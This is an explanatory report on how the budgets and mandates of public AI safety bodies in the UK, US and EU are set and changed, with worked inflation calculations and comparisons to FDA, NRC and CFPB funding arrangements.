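# How public AI safety bodies' budgets and mandates change after they are created

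## What public AI safety bodies are and how governments fund them

An AI safety body is a public organisation that tests, studies or oversees advanced AI for a government, whatever its name and whether or not it can issue orders. The first ones were set up in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called that release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The United States set up its own body the same year, the European Union followed in January 2024, and several other countries have done so since. These bodies focus mainly on frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time.

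Public AI safety bodies are small and sit inside much larger departments. Governments fund them through budget procedures that long predate them, and set out their tasks in documents ranging from an EU regulation to a web page. These procedures and documents affect how the bodies' budgets and mandates can change later.

### What the three main bodies do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, does its own research on safeguards and on keeping AI systems under control, and advises British ministers and allied governments. It has more than 100 technical staff.

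The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of the same name, CAISSI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of foreign rivals.

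The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and helps national authorities apply the rest of that law. It also promotes the use of trustworthy AI in Europe.

These bodies differ greatly in what they can make a company do. The UK institute and the US centre rely on research and voluntary testing, in which developers choose to hand over their models. In May 2026 the US centre reached new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering evaluations before release and other research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The British government said in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for a company's decision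 to release one.

Standard-setting means writing down how to measure or secure something so that others can adopt the method. The US centre works with NIST staff and industry on voluntary standards, though a regulator or a large customer can later insist that companies follow them. American politicians differ somewhat on how much of the centre's effort should go to standards. At a congressional hearing covered by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Representative Jay Obernolte praised the centre's model evaluations as part of a toolbox for the regulators of individual industries. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, wanted the centre to concentrate on standards.

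Of these three bodies, only the AI Office can compel developers to act. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the AI Act lets the Office demand documents from a developer (Article 91), evaluate a model, with access to its source code if needed (Article 92), and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market (Article 93). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

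If a budget cut halved the AI Office's staff, the law would still provide for fines, but fewer investigations would lead to one. A body that tests by agreement has no such legal power, so after a cut it would have to rely on its remaining staff and computers and on developers' goodwill.

### How money reaches the US centre

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if a law provides it. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, sets out the steps.

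The cycle begins with the president's request, due on the first Monday in February for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. Agencies add detailed justifications to the request, but neither binds Congress. For fiscal year 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million, a decrease of about $628 million. The congressional agreement of January 2026 gave the agency $1.85 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

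An authorisation is a law that creates a body or permits spending on it, without providing the money. It may name a sum, which is then a ceiling under House and Senate rules, but Congress can authorise a programme and never fund it. Congress also funds programmes it has not authorised. It can do so because the requirement to fund only authorised purposes comes from the two chambers' own rules, not the Constitution, and the appropriation in effect becomes its own authorisation. This, together with the general statutes under which NIST works, helps to explain how the US centre could receive money when no law had established it.

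An appropriation is a law that provides budget authority, the legal power to commit the government to pay, normally for one year. Each chamber of Congress has twelve appropriations subcommittees, each responsible for one bill. The bill that covers NIST also covers the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and NASA. The subcommittees normally work under spending ceilings, so extra money for AI testing has to come out of something else in the same bill. Both chambers must then pass an identical text, and the president must sign it. In the Senate, it can take 60 of 100 votes to end debate on the bill.

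The appropriations act gives lump sums to large accounts. The US centre has no account of its own, so its money comes from NIST's research account, which is about $1.2 billion for 2026. Committees give more detailed instructions in the reports and explanatory statements that accompany the bill, and the exact wording of these matters. The 2026 statement set a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement science ("no less than $55,000,000") but only a maximum for work through the US centre ("up to $10,000,000"), which would allow NIST to spend nothing on it.

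Politicians tend to leave out the words "up to". The direction that gave the centre its first money, for fiscal year 2024, was also for up to $10 million. The senators who had asked for it welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

Even a floor is weaker than it looks if it appears only in a committee's text. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) and *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) both state the general rule that report language alone does not bind an agency as a statute does. The exception is when the act itself refers to the explanatory statement and so makes its figures part of the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applied this exception to the 2008 appropriations act and concluded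 that agencies had to follow the provisions to which the act referred. The 2024 act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2024), gave the explanatory statement only the same effect as one from a conference committee of the two chambers, which does not by itself turn every figure into law. But the same committees will write next year's bill, and Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow their directions.

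Congress usually finishes its regular appropriations bills after the fiscal year starts on 1 October. Saturno and Lynch found only four years since fiscal 1977 in which all of them became law before that date, most recently fiscal 1997. Congress covers the gap with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at last year's level. Most of these laws also forbid new programmes, which is a problem for a new body that had planned to grow, though Congress can write in exceptions, called anomalies. If neither a regular act nor a stopgap is in force, the agency has to halt most of its operations.

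Spending comes last, in two stages. An agency obligates money when it makes a binding commitment, such as signing a contract, and the later payment is an outlay. If the US centre orders computing time in September and pays in November, the obligation belongs to one fiscal year and the outlay to the next. An agency may not legally spend more than its appropriation, and may spend less only in limited circumstances. These limits apply to the sum in the act, so under an "up to" direction the centre's share can shrink while NIST's total stays the same.

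### How money reaches the British and European bodies

British budgets pass through fewer public steps. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review, with separate limits for day-to-day spending and investment. Each department then divides its total among its programmes. That division decides the AI Security Institute's budget, because the institute is a directorate of its department and has no separate legal existence. The chancellor (the finance minister) can add money between reviews in the yearly Budget, which sets out tax and spending plans. Parliament must also approve departments' spending every year, but it votes on categories far broader than one institute.

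The institute's first funding came through a special announcement in April 2023, when the prime minister and the technology secretary promised £100 million to start a Foundation Model Taskforce, on top of £900 million for computing in that year's Budget, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, was meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. It became the institute on 2 November 2023, when the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a "permanent footing". The work on public-sector uses of AI and on national capability stayed in the department, so the £100 million is a poor guide to what safety testing alone received.

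Ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. Such a promise does not bind the next spending review, and ministers did not mention inflation when they made it. Funding over several years is best compared in real terms, meaning corrected for inflation. The institute now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. If that amount stayed the same while prices rose by 3% a year, after four years it would buy what £58.6 million buys today, an 11% cut that would need no announcement. The figure also excludes some of the institute's resources, above all its priority access to public supercomputers.

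The EU plans its spending in seven-year frameworks, and the one for 2021 to 2027 was already running when the AI Office was created, so the Commission reallocated money it already had. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), permanent officials came from the host directorate. The Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects in fields such as supercomputing and cybersecurity, was to pay for contract staff and running costs.

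National governments questioned how the Commission would staff and fund the AI Office. Kroet (2024), in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, reported from the minutes of a meeting with diplomats that the Commission wanted about 100 people, 80 recruited from outside and 20 transferred, and was not counting on additional financing within the framework. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance about staffing. In a Council of the EU document on changes to the 2024 budget, the full package added about €5.8 billion in spending, while the AI Office appears as an adjustment to the remarks on one Digital Europe budget line.

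### Who can change a mandate

A mandate is the job a body is meant to do. It can come from a statute, an executive decision, or the body's own published remit, and different people can change each.

Only a legislature can amend a statute. In the US, this requires the approval of both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature; in Britain, an act of Parliament; and in the EU, agreement between the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Annual appropriations acts seldom change other statutes. According to Stiff, American courts presume that an appropriations act leaves other law unchanged and that any change it does make lasts only for the fiscal year.

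The UK institute and the US centre both began with an executive decision. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October; a policy paper on its functions followed a week later. In the US, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick designated the centre as industry's main point of contact, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A successor can undo such decisions without a vote. Obernolte wants to write the centre into law for this reason, and told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency.

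The internal remit is the easiest to change, since the body's own leadership can do it. Under its founding paper, the British institute could adjust its activities within its mission, and its three functions (evaluations, research and the exchange of information) were only the initial ones. A new research agenda can therefore change what the institute works on without a minister's decision.

The AI Act gives enforcement powers to the Commission, which created the AI Office by a separate decision to exercise them. The Commission noted in that decision that it might revise it once the Act had passed. The Commission can reorganise the Office on its own authority, but it would need the legislature to amend the Act before it could give up the powers.

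| Body | Founding date | Host department | Legal basis at founding | First money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial decision, no statute | £100 million in start-up funding for the preceding taskforce (April 2023) |
| US centre | 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision, no statute of its own | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) |
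| EU AI Office | 24 January 2024, in force from 21 February | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology | Commission decision, ahead of the AI Act | No new money: redeployed staff and Digital Europe Programme funds |

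## How to tell whether a body is growing or shrinking

A body can shrink even as its budget grows. If it gets 2% more cash in a year when its costs rise by 5%, it can buy less. If the number of models it has to test also doubles that year, it has far less for each one. So it helps to work out the cash budget first, then the budget in real terms, and then the money or staff available per unit of work, such as one frontier model tested before release.

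The UK institute is a good body to practise on, because its department has published a figure for it for every year to 2029/30.

### Cash

In its October 2025 research and development plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In cash terms, this is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. In a footnote, DSIT says the money is to "maintain current operations" but doesn't explain the cut, which may reflect one-off costs in 2025/26.

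In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million would go to the institute. This was the same money, but it looked like more because the figure covered four years at £60 million a year. Any multi-year total should be divided by the number of years before it is compared with other figures.

The neighbouring lines in the same table also help, because they show whether the whole department is short of money. DSIT was not, as it expected its research budget to grow in real terms. Between 2025/26 and 2029/30, the plan raises funding for the National Measurement System by 12% and for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, by 13%. Of the nine lines in the table, only the institute and the UK's contribution to EU programmes end lower than they started. The department explained the fall in the EU line, which comes partly from a guarantee scheme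 that is winding down.

The starting figure can also be revised. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a mid-year update for Parliament, raised the institute's 2025/26 figure to £69.0 million, which makes the drop to £60 million a 13% cut. The update also shows the institute growing by 100%, from zero the previous year, and explains that it "was established at the start of 2025-26". That growth rate is misleading because ministers had launched the institute in November 2023.

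A body's own description of its funding can easily be a year or more out of date. The AI Security Institute's website still lists its funding as £66 million per financial year, although the plan has put the figure at £60 million since April 2026.

The safest method is to compare plans with plans and outturn (what the department spent) with outturn. DSIT warns that its planned figures are a guide and may not match the outturn, partly because it can move money between years and away from programmes that underspend.

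### Real terms

To convert a future budget into today's prices, divide it by the rise in prices between now and then:

real-terms value = cash in year *t* ÷ (1 + inflation)^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years after the starting year, so for 2029/30 it is 4. With inflation at 2% a year, prices rise by a factor of 1.02^4, or 1.082, and £60 million divided by 1.082 is £55.4 million. That is 16% below the £66 million of 2025/26.

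An inflation rate of 2% may be too low an assumption. UK inflation was 3.5% at the time of the October 2026 Budget, according to *El Gobierno británico estima que el crecimiento económico será este año del* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. If prices rose at that rate throughout, the last £60 million would be worth £52.3 million, 21% less than the starting amount.

| Financial year | Planned cash (October 2025) | In 2025/26 prices, 2% inflation | Change from 2025/26 | In 2025/26 prices, 3.5% inflation |
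|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | – | £66.0m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | −11% | £58.0m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | −13% | £56.0m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | −14% | £54.1m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | −16% | £52.3m |

Most of the loss comes from the cash cut in the first year. After that, 2% inflation reduces the budget's real value by a little over £1 million a year. Over the four years, the institute would have about £36 million less, in 2025/26 prices, than if its budget had kept pace with inflation from £66 million.

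General inflation is also the wrong index for a body that mainly needs scarce specialists. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the institute's budget goes on technical pay, which rises by 6% a year because AI companies are bidding for the same people, and the other half goes on things whose prices rise by 2% a year. The cost of the 2025/26 operation would rise by 17% in four years. A budget of £60 million would then buy what £51.2 million bought at the start, a fall of 22% from the 2025/26 budget. An actual calculation needs the body's own pay bill.

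The effect on staff could be much larger than 22%, depending on what else the institute can cut. If it could not cut its other costs at all, they would grow from £33 million to £35.7 million, leaving £24.3 million for pay. The original technical team would now cost £41.7 million, so the institute could afford 42% fewer technical staff. This is an extreme case, since managers would probably cut some computing or grants first, but it shows why a reader should ask which costs are fixed.

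### Adding the October 2026 money

All of this describes the plan as of October 2025. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and standards work. The announcement does not give the years for this money, though the same list specifies £23 million for the AI Economics Institute "over the next three years". Professional Security's *Budget comments*, which covered the Budget itself a few days later, also gives no period for the £120 million.

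Whether the institute is still growing at the end of the decade depends on the missing years. The table below assumes that the £120 million is added to the planned £60 million a year in equal yearly amounts, and that inflation is 2%.

| If the £120m covers | Extra per year | 2028/29 budget against 2025/26, real terms | 2029/30 budget against 2025/26, real terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, 2027/28 to 2028/29 | £60m | +71% | −16% |
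| Three years, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | +43% | +40% |
| Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | +28% | +26% |
| Five years, 2027/28 to 2031/32 | £24m | +20% | +18% |

The institute grows substantially for a while in every version, so the 2025 plan no longer justifies calling it a shrinking body. But under the two-year version, its budget halves in cash terms in 2029/30, just after it has used the extra money to hire people. A director who did not know which version was true would have reason to offer short contracts or to spend on computing instead of staff.

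The department's next table of allocations, or its next Estimate to Parliament, should settle the question. But the figures for later years may still change, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) looks ahead to another spending review, which could reset all of them.

### Money and staff per unit of work

A body's workload can grow faster than its budget, even when the budget is rising in real terms. Older agencies have long had this problem with audits and inspections. For an AI safety body, the obvious unit of work is a frontier model tested before release.

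DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. If the count runs from the institute's launch to March 2026, that is about 12 models a year, or £5.5 million of the 2025/26 budget per model. This far overstates the cost of a test, because the budget also pays for research and grants. The ratio is useful for tracking change over time, though a yearly count of models would be better for this than a running total.

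Dividing the real-terms budget by the workload, each as a percentage of its starting level, shows how the ratio has changed without requiring the true cost of a test. Under the original plan, the 2029/30 budget is 84% of its starting level. If the number of models to test grew by 15% a year, the workload would reach 175% of its starting level. Dividing 84 by 175 gives 0.48, so the institute would have 52% less to spend on each model. With the £120 million spread over three years, its total budget would be 40% higher in real terms, but it would still have 20% less for each model.

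The work needed to test one model also changes over time. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is about a fivefold increase in a year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. A model that can work for hours or days has to be tested on tasks of that length, which takes more computing time and leaves much more output for staff to read.

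However, testing gets cheaper as the tools improve. The institute built a testing platform called Inspect, which lets researchers reuse evaluations, and AI can do some of the work that staff used to do. A fall in spending per model might therefore mean that the tests have become more superficial or that the body has become more efficient. Knowing how long the testers had with each model and how many kinds of risk they covered would help to tell which.

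Another useful measure is coverage, the share of new frontier models that the body tested before release. A body that tests 12 of the 15 frontier models released in one year covers 80% of them. If it tests 12 of 30 the next year, its output is the same but its coverage has halved. However, someone has to decide which models count as frontier models, and a narrow definition makes coverage look better.

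Governments can also add work of a different kind. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and the prime minister has offered its expertise to other countries and independent evaluations to companies. A count of models tested would include none of this. New bodies may also take some work away from the institute. Professional Security reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Money for such a unit raises national spending on AI safety without enlarging the institute.

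### Why press reports disagree about the UK and US budgets

Journalists often compare the UK institute with the US centre, and two reports from 2026 give different ratios. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British body's funding at almost six times the American one's. In late November, an Associated Press story, published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

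The gap between the two reports appears to come from what each one counted, not from a cut to the US centre's budget. Transformer counted $15 million for the centre, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress.

The British figure seems to differ too. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, which implies about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate:

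- £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million.
- £60 million is about $80 million, or 8.0 times $10 million.

These closely match the two published ratios. The other two combinations give 5.4 (£60 million against $15 million) and 8.8 (£66 million against $10 million), so the full range is about five to nine. If the £120 million covers three years, the British budget would be £100 million, and its ratio to the $10 million would rise above 13 without any change at the US centre.

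It makes sense to include the loan when comparing what the two bodies can spend this year, but not when comparing lasting support, because the loan runs for only two years. In both cases, the British and American figures should come from the same year, as nearly as the two countries' different financial years allow.

Even a careful budget ratio is a poor measure of how much work each body can do. According to Transformer, the UK institute has more than three times the staff of the US centre, a much smaller gap than the one between their budgets. The UK budget also excludes the institute's access to public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion.

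### Signs that do not appear in a budget

A body can lose people or influence while its budget stays the same. Most of the signs are public, but each has innocent explanations.

| Sign | How to check it | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Compare filled posts with planned posts, using annual reports, job pages or freedom-of-information requests | The body has less capacity than its budget suggests | That it is shrinking, since a growing body also has open posts |
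| Acting heads | Note the titles and dates on the body's website and signed letters | The government has not settled who should lead the body | That the body has lost money or staff |
| Departures | Compare staff pages and lists of authors from two dates | The body has lost particular skills | That it is smaller, unless nobody replaced the people who left |
| Reports no longer published | Check the dates on its publications page, and old copies in web archives | Outsiders can see less of its work | That the work has stopped |
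| Models released untested | Read the model card, the document a developer publishes with a new model | The developer credits the body with no findings | That the body did no testing, or that lack of money was the reason |
| A gap between the sum requested and the sum enacted | Put the president's request beside the final act and its explanatory statement | Whether the administration or Congress wants to spend more | How much the body will actually receive |

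Staff numbers can be hard to interpret because bodies tend to publish a round minimum. The UK institute's "100+ technical staff" would still be true if the number fell from 170 to 110. An exact count on the same date each year, along with the number of staff who left, would be much more useful.

The UK institute grew in the same financial year that it got an interim director, so having an acting head was a poor guide to its size. Transformer reports that the interim director was appointed in September 2025. That financial year, the department raised the institute's budget by £3 million, and the institute's technical staff grew to over 100. By November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors, without "interim" in their title.

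The American signs were more worrying, though they had little to do with the size of the budget. According to Transformer, the White House removed the US centre's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. It reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's new testing agreements. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

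Yet two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research. Anyone who watched only its publications page would have wrongly concluded that this work had ended. The article concluded that the centre had been sidelined but was not under threat. That seems right on this evidence. The events show that the centre lost independence and visibility, but staff and testing figures would be needed to show that it also lost capacity.

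Model cards gave similar evidence. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none from the US centre. But the US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, so a body may have tested a model even if the card doesn't credit it. The centre may have found nothing new, or may have reported its findings only inside government. Several cards in a row without a credit are stronger evidence than one, especially if they repeatedly credit another country's institute.

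Congress can give an agency more or less than the administration requests. For fiscal year 2026 it gave NIST more than twice the requested amount, so the request would have been a very bad forecast of the agency's budget. Sums in draft bills are even weaker evidence. Transformer describes one draft that would authorise $100 million for the centre and a second bill that was limited to $20 million by a procedural ceiling. The centre's appropriation that year was $10 million. In Britain, departments negotiate with the Treasury in private, so there is usually no published request to compare with the final budget. The nearest substitute is the gap between the planned budget and the outturn, which is available only after the year ends.

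## Choosing where the money comes from

The UK institute's budget depends on ministers, and the US centre's depends on one line in a committee's explanatory statement. Anyone founding a similar body will want funding that is harder to cut. Older agencies have tried most of the alternatives, including charging the companies they regulate and drawing on the central bank's income. Politicians could still cut these agencies or disrupt their work, but the funding source affected who could do so and how much warning the agency had.

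| Source | Who can cut it | How fast | Dependence it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature, or the host agency if the law sets only a maximum | Within a year | On a few committee members and the host agency's managers |
| Multi-year settlement | The finance ministry and the host department | At the next review, or sooner if ministers reopen the plan | On the department's ministers |
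| Fees or a levy on industry | The legislature; also payers, by leaving the market | At renewal, or yearly if the legislature must also release the money | On the industry's support at renewal |
| A share of another public body's income | The legislature, or the official who requests the money | One new law, or one quarter without a request | On that official and on the other body's finances |
| Loan | The lender, under the loan's terms | On a date known in advance | On finding money to repay or replace it |
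| Gift | The donor | When the current gift runs out | On the donor's goodwill |
| Free access to models | The company | The same day | On the company whose model the body is testing |

Yearly budget votes can protect a body as well as threaten it. Congress could reject the administration's request to cut NIST's 2026 budget because it votes on the agency's funding every year. A multi-year settlement like the British one makes it easier to offer staff long contracts, though ministers can revise it before it ends.

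Loans and gifts suit one-off costs better than salaries. Any post that the US centre pays for with its two-year federal loan will need other funding in the third year. New York's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will evaluate AI systems and help to review companies' safety plans, started with $55 million in "donations and capital", according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, slightly more than Congress gave the US centre for 2026. A centre funded this way would have to raise money again while judging companies that could afford to donate.

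A body that tests companies' models by agreement depends on those companies even if its public funding is secure, because they can withdraw access at any time. A legal right of access would solve this without raising any money. Senator Mark Warner proposed one in July 2026, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes it as part of what would be the first federal mandate for pre-release access to frontier models.

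### Drug companies' fees

Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products. Companies pay a fee when they apply for approval of a drug and a yearly fee for each product on the market. In return, the FDA commits to targets for the speed of its reviews and reports on them in its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

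The fees soon became the programme's main source of money. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency collected $329 million in the first five years and $5.26 billion in the five years to 2022, 16 times as much without adjusting for inflation. In fiscal year 2025, fees paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on drug review, or 77%. The programme used 5,153 staff-years of work that year, 16% more than in 2021.

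Reviews also became much faster. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the programme with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before Americans could get medicines already on sale abroad. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that extra staff shortened reviews whether fees or taxes paid for them. If so, an appropriation of the same size would have shortened reviews just as much. The advantage of fees was political, since companies were willing to pay for faster decisions.

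Critics argue that this arrangement ties the regulator to the industry. The FDA gets most of its drug-review money from companies and discusses its targets with them before each renewal. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it is mainly an argument against tight deadlines, which Congress could also impose on an agency funded entirely by taxes.

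Defenders of the fees can reply that no company buys a decision. The FDA pools the fees, and a company owes its application fee when it applies, whatever the outcome. The agency aims to raise 80% of the fee revenue from products already on the market. In 2025, companies paid about $404,000 for each of 2,781 such products, so offending one manufacturer would cost the agency little.

That is a good answer to the objection that individual companies have too much influence, but a weaker answer when the industry acts together. The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it has done every five years. The agency therefore has a strong reason to agree on terms that the industry will support in Congress.

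Congress also set conditions to stop fees from replacing taxes. The FDA may collect and spend fees only if its general appropriation and its own spending of tax money on drug review both stay above their 1997 levels, adjusted for inflation. American Action Forum's *Primer* calls this a "key guardrail", but in practice the minimums are low. In 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of tax money on drug review and spent $399 million, so it could have spent 28% less and still met the condition. Its general appropriation was more than twice the required minimum. If Congress cut funding below the minimums, the FDA would lose the fees too, which should deter a deep cut but would make one more damaging if it happened.

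The fees did not end the yearly vote either, because each year's appropriations act must specify how much the FDA may collect. In some earlier years the agency collected more than the act allowed for. It still holds $79 million of that money and cannot spend it.

The administration can also cut staff whose salaries come largely from industry. In 2025 it eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly 20% of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). Staff-years spent on drug review still rose that year, but this yearly average may understate the effect of departures partway through. Unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million, mainly because the agency collected more and spent less on operating costs. A reserve like this can keep reviews going through a government shutdown only if the agency still has staff to do them.

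### Nuclear licence fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. For fiscal year 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out the calculation:

- The total budget is $971.5 million.
- Excluded activities, such as support for state regulators, account for $152.6 million.
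- After small billing adjustments, licensees and applicants must pay $818.8 million, or 84% of the budget.
- Of this, $188.2 million comes from charges for particular services, such as reviewing an application, at $337 an hour.
- The other $630.6 million comes from annual fees.

Operating power reactors owe $527.6 million of the annual fees. The NRC divides this equally among 95 reactors, which makes $5.554 million each.

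Although the NRC recovers its money from industry, it cannot choose its own size, because Congress still sets its budget in a yearly appropriations act. The commission expected to have about 121 fewer staff working directly on its main tasks in 2026, mostly because of the government's deferred resignation programme and other voluntary departures. Its hourly rate rose by 6% because it had to spread its overheads over fewer of these staff. In May 2025 the president also ordered the NRC, by executive order, to cap its charges for reviews. Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC cannot charge that applicant for further hours.

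Because 95 reactors pay the annual fee, the closure of one would raise the fee for each of the others by only about 1% if costs stayed the same. A separate cap limits the fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, now $6.537 million. If costs stayed the same, 14 reactors could close before the fee reached that limit.

The NRC's smaller groups of licensees are a better guide to what might happen with AI developers. Only one uranium recovery company pays an annual fee, and its bill rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in a year, mainly because the NRC put more resources into changing its inspection procedures. Another group, which includes research reactors, has two paying members because most of the others are exempt. To keep those two members' fees stable, the NRC raised the amount of the group's costs that it charges to taxpayers instead of licensees from $1.3 million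 to $7.5 million.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also charges new entrants less. Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for certain work, less than half the normal rate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026). An AI levy with few payers would probably need similar relief for newcomers, and so some tax money to cover the shortfall.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

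Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to police consumer lending, and tried to fund it without a yearly vote in Congress. Each quarter the bureau's director decides how much it needs, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a yearly cap.

Lenders' trade associations argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution's rule on appropriations. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the argument seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law authorising spending from a specified source for specified purposes. Congress does not have to renew it every year. On that reasoning, Congress could lawfully fund an AI safety body in a similar way.

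The victory did little to protect the bureau from Congress. In July 2025, Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. That limited the bureau to $445 million, 43% below its 2024 figure of $785.4 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026). Congress made the cut in a budget reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Appropriations bills usually need 60 votes, so in this respect the permanent formula was easier to cut than a yearly appropriation.

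The executive then tried to cut off the bureau's funding completely. Since 2022 the Federal Reserve had been paying more in interest than it earned. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits, so the bureau could draw no money while the Federal Reserve had no profits, as Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB’s Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction* explains. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who had spoken of closing it, relied on this opinion and requested no money.

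In December, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled in a staff union's existing lawsuit over planned mass dismissals that "earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve earned. She called the new interpretation a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau of funding (Fortune, 2025). Vought then requested $145 million for January to March 2026, about a third of the yearly cap, and the bureau received it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Receives Funding for Continued Operations*, 2026). In March, a second federal judge, Edward Davila, also found the refusal to request funds unlawful, in a suit by three community groups (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds*, 2026).

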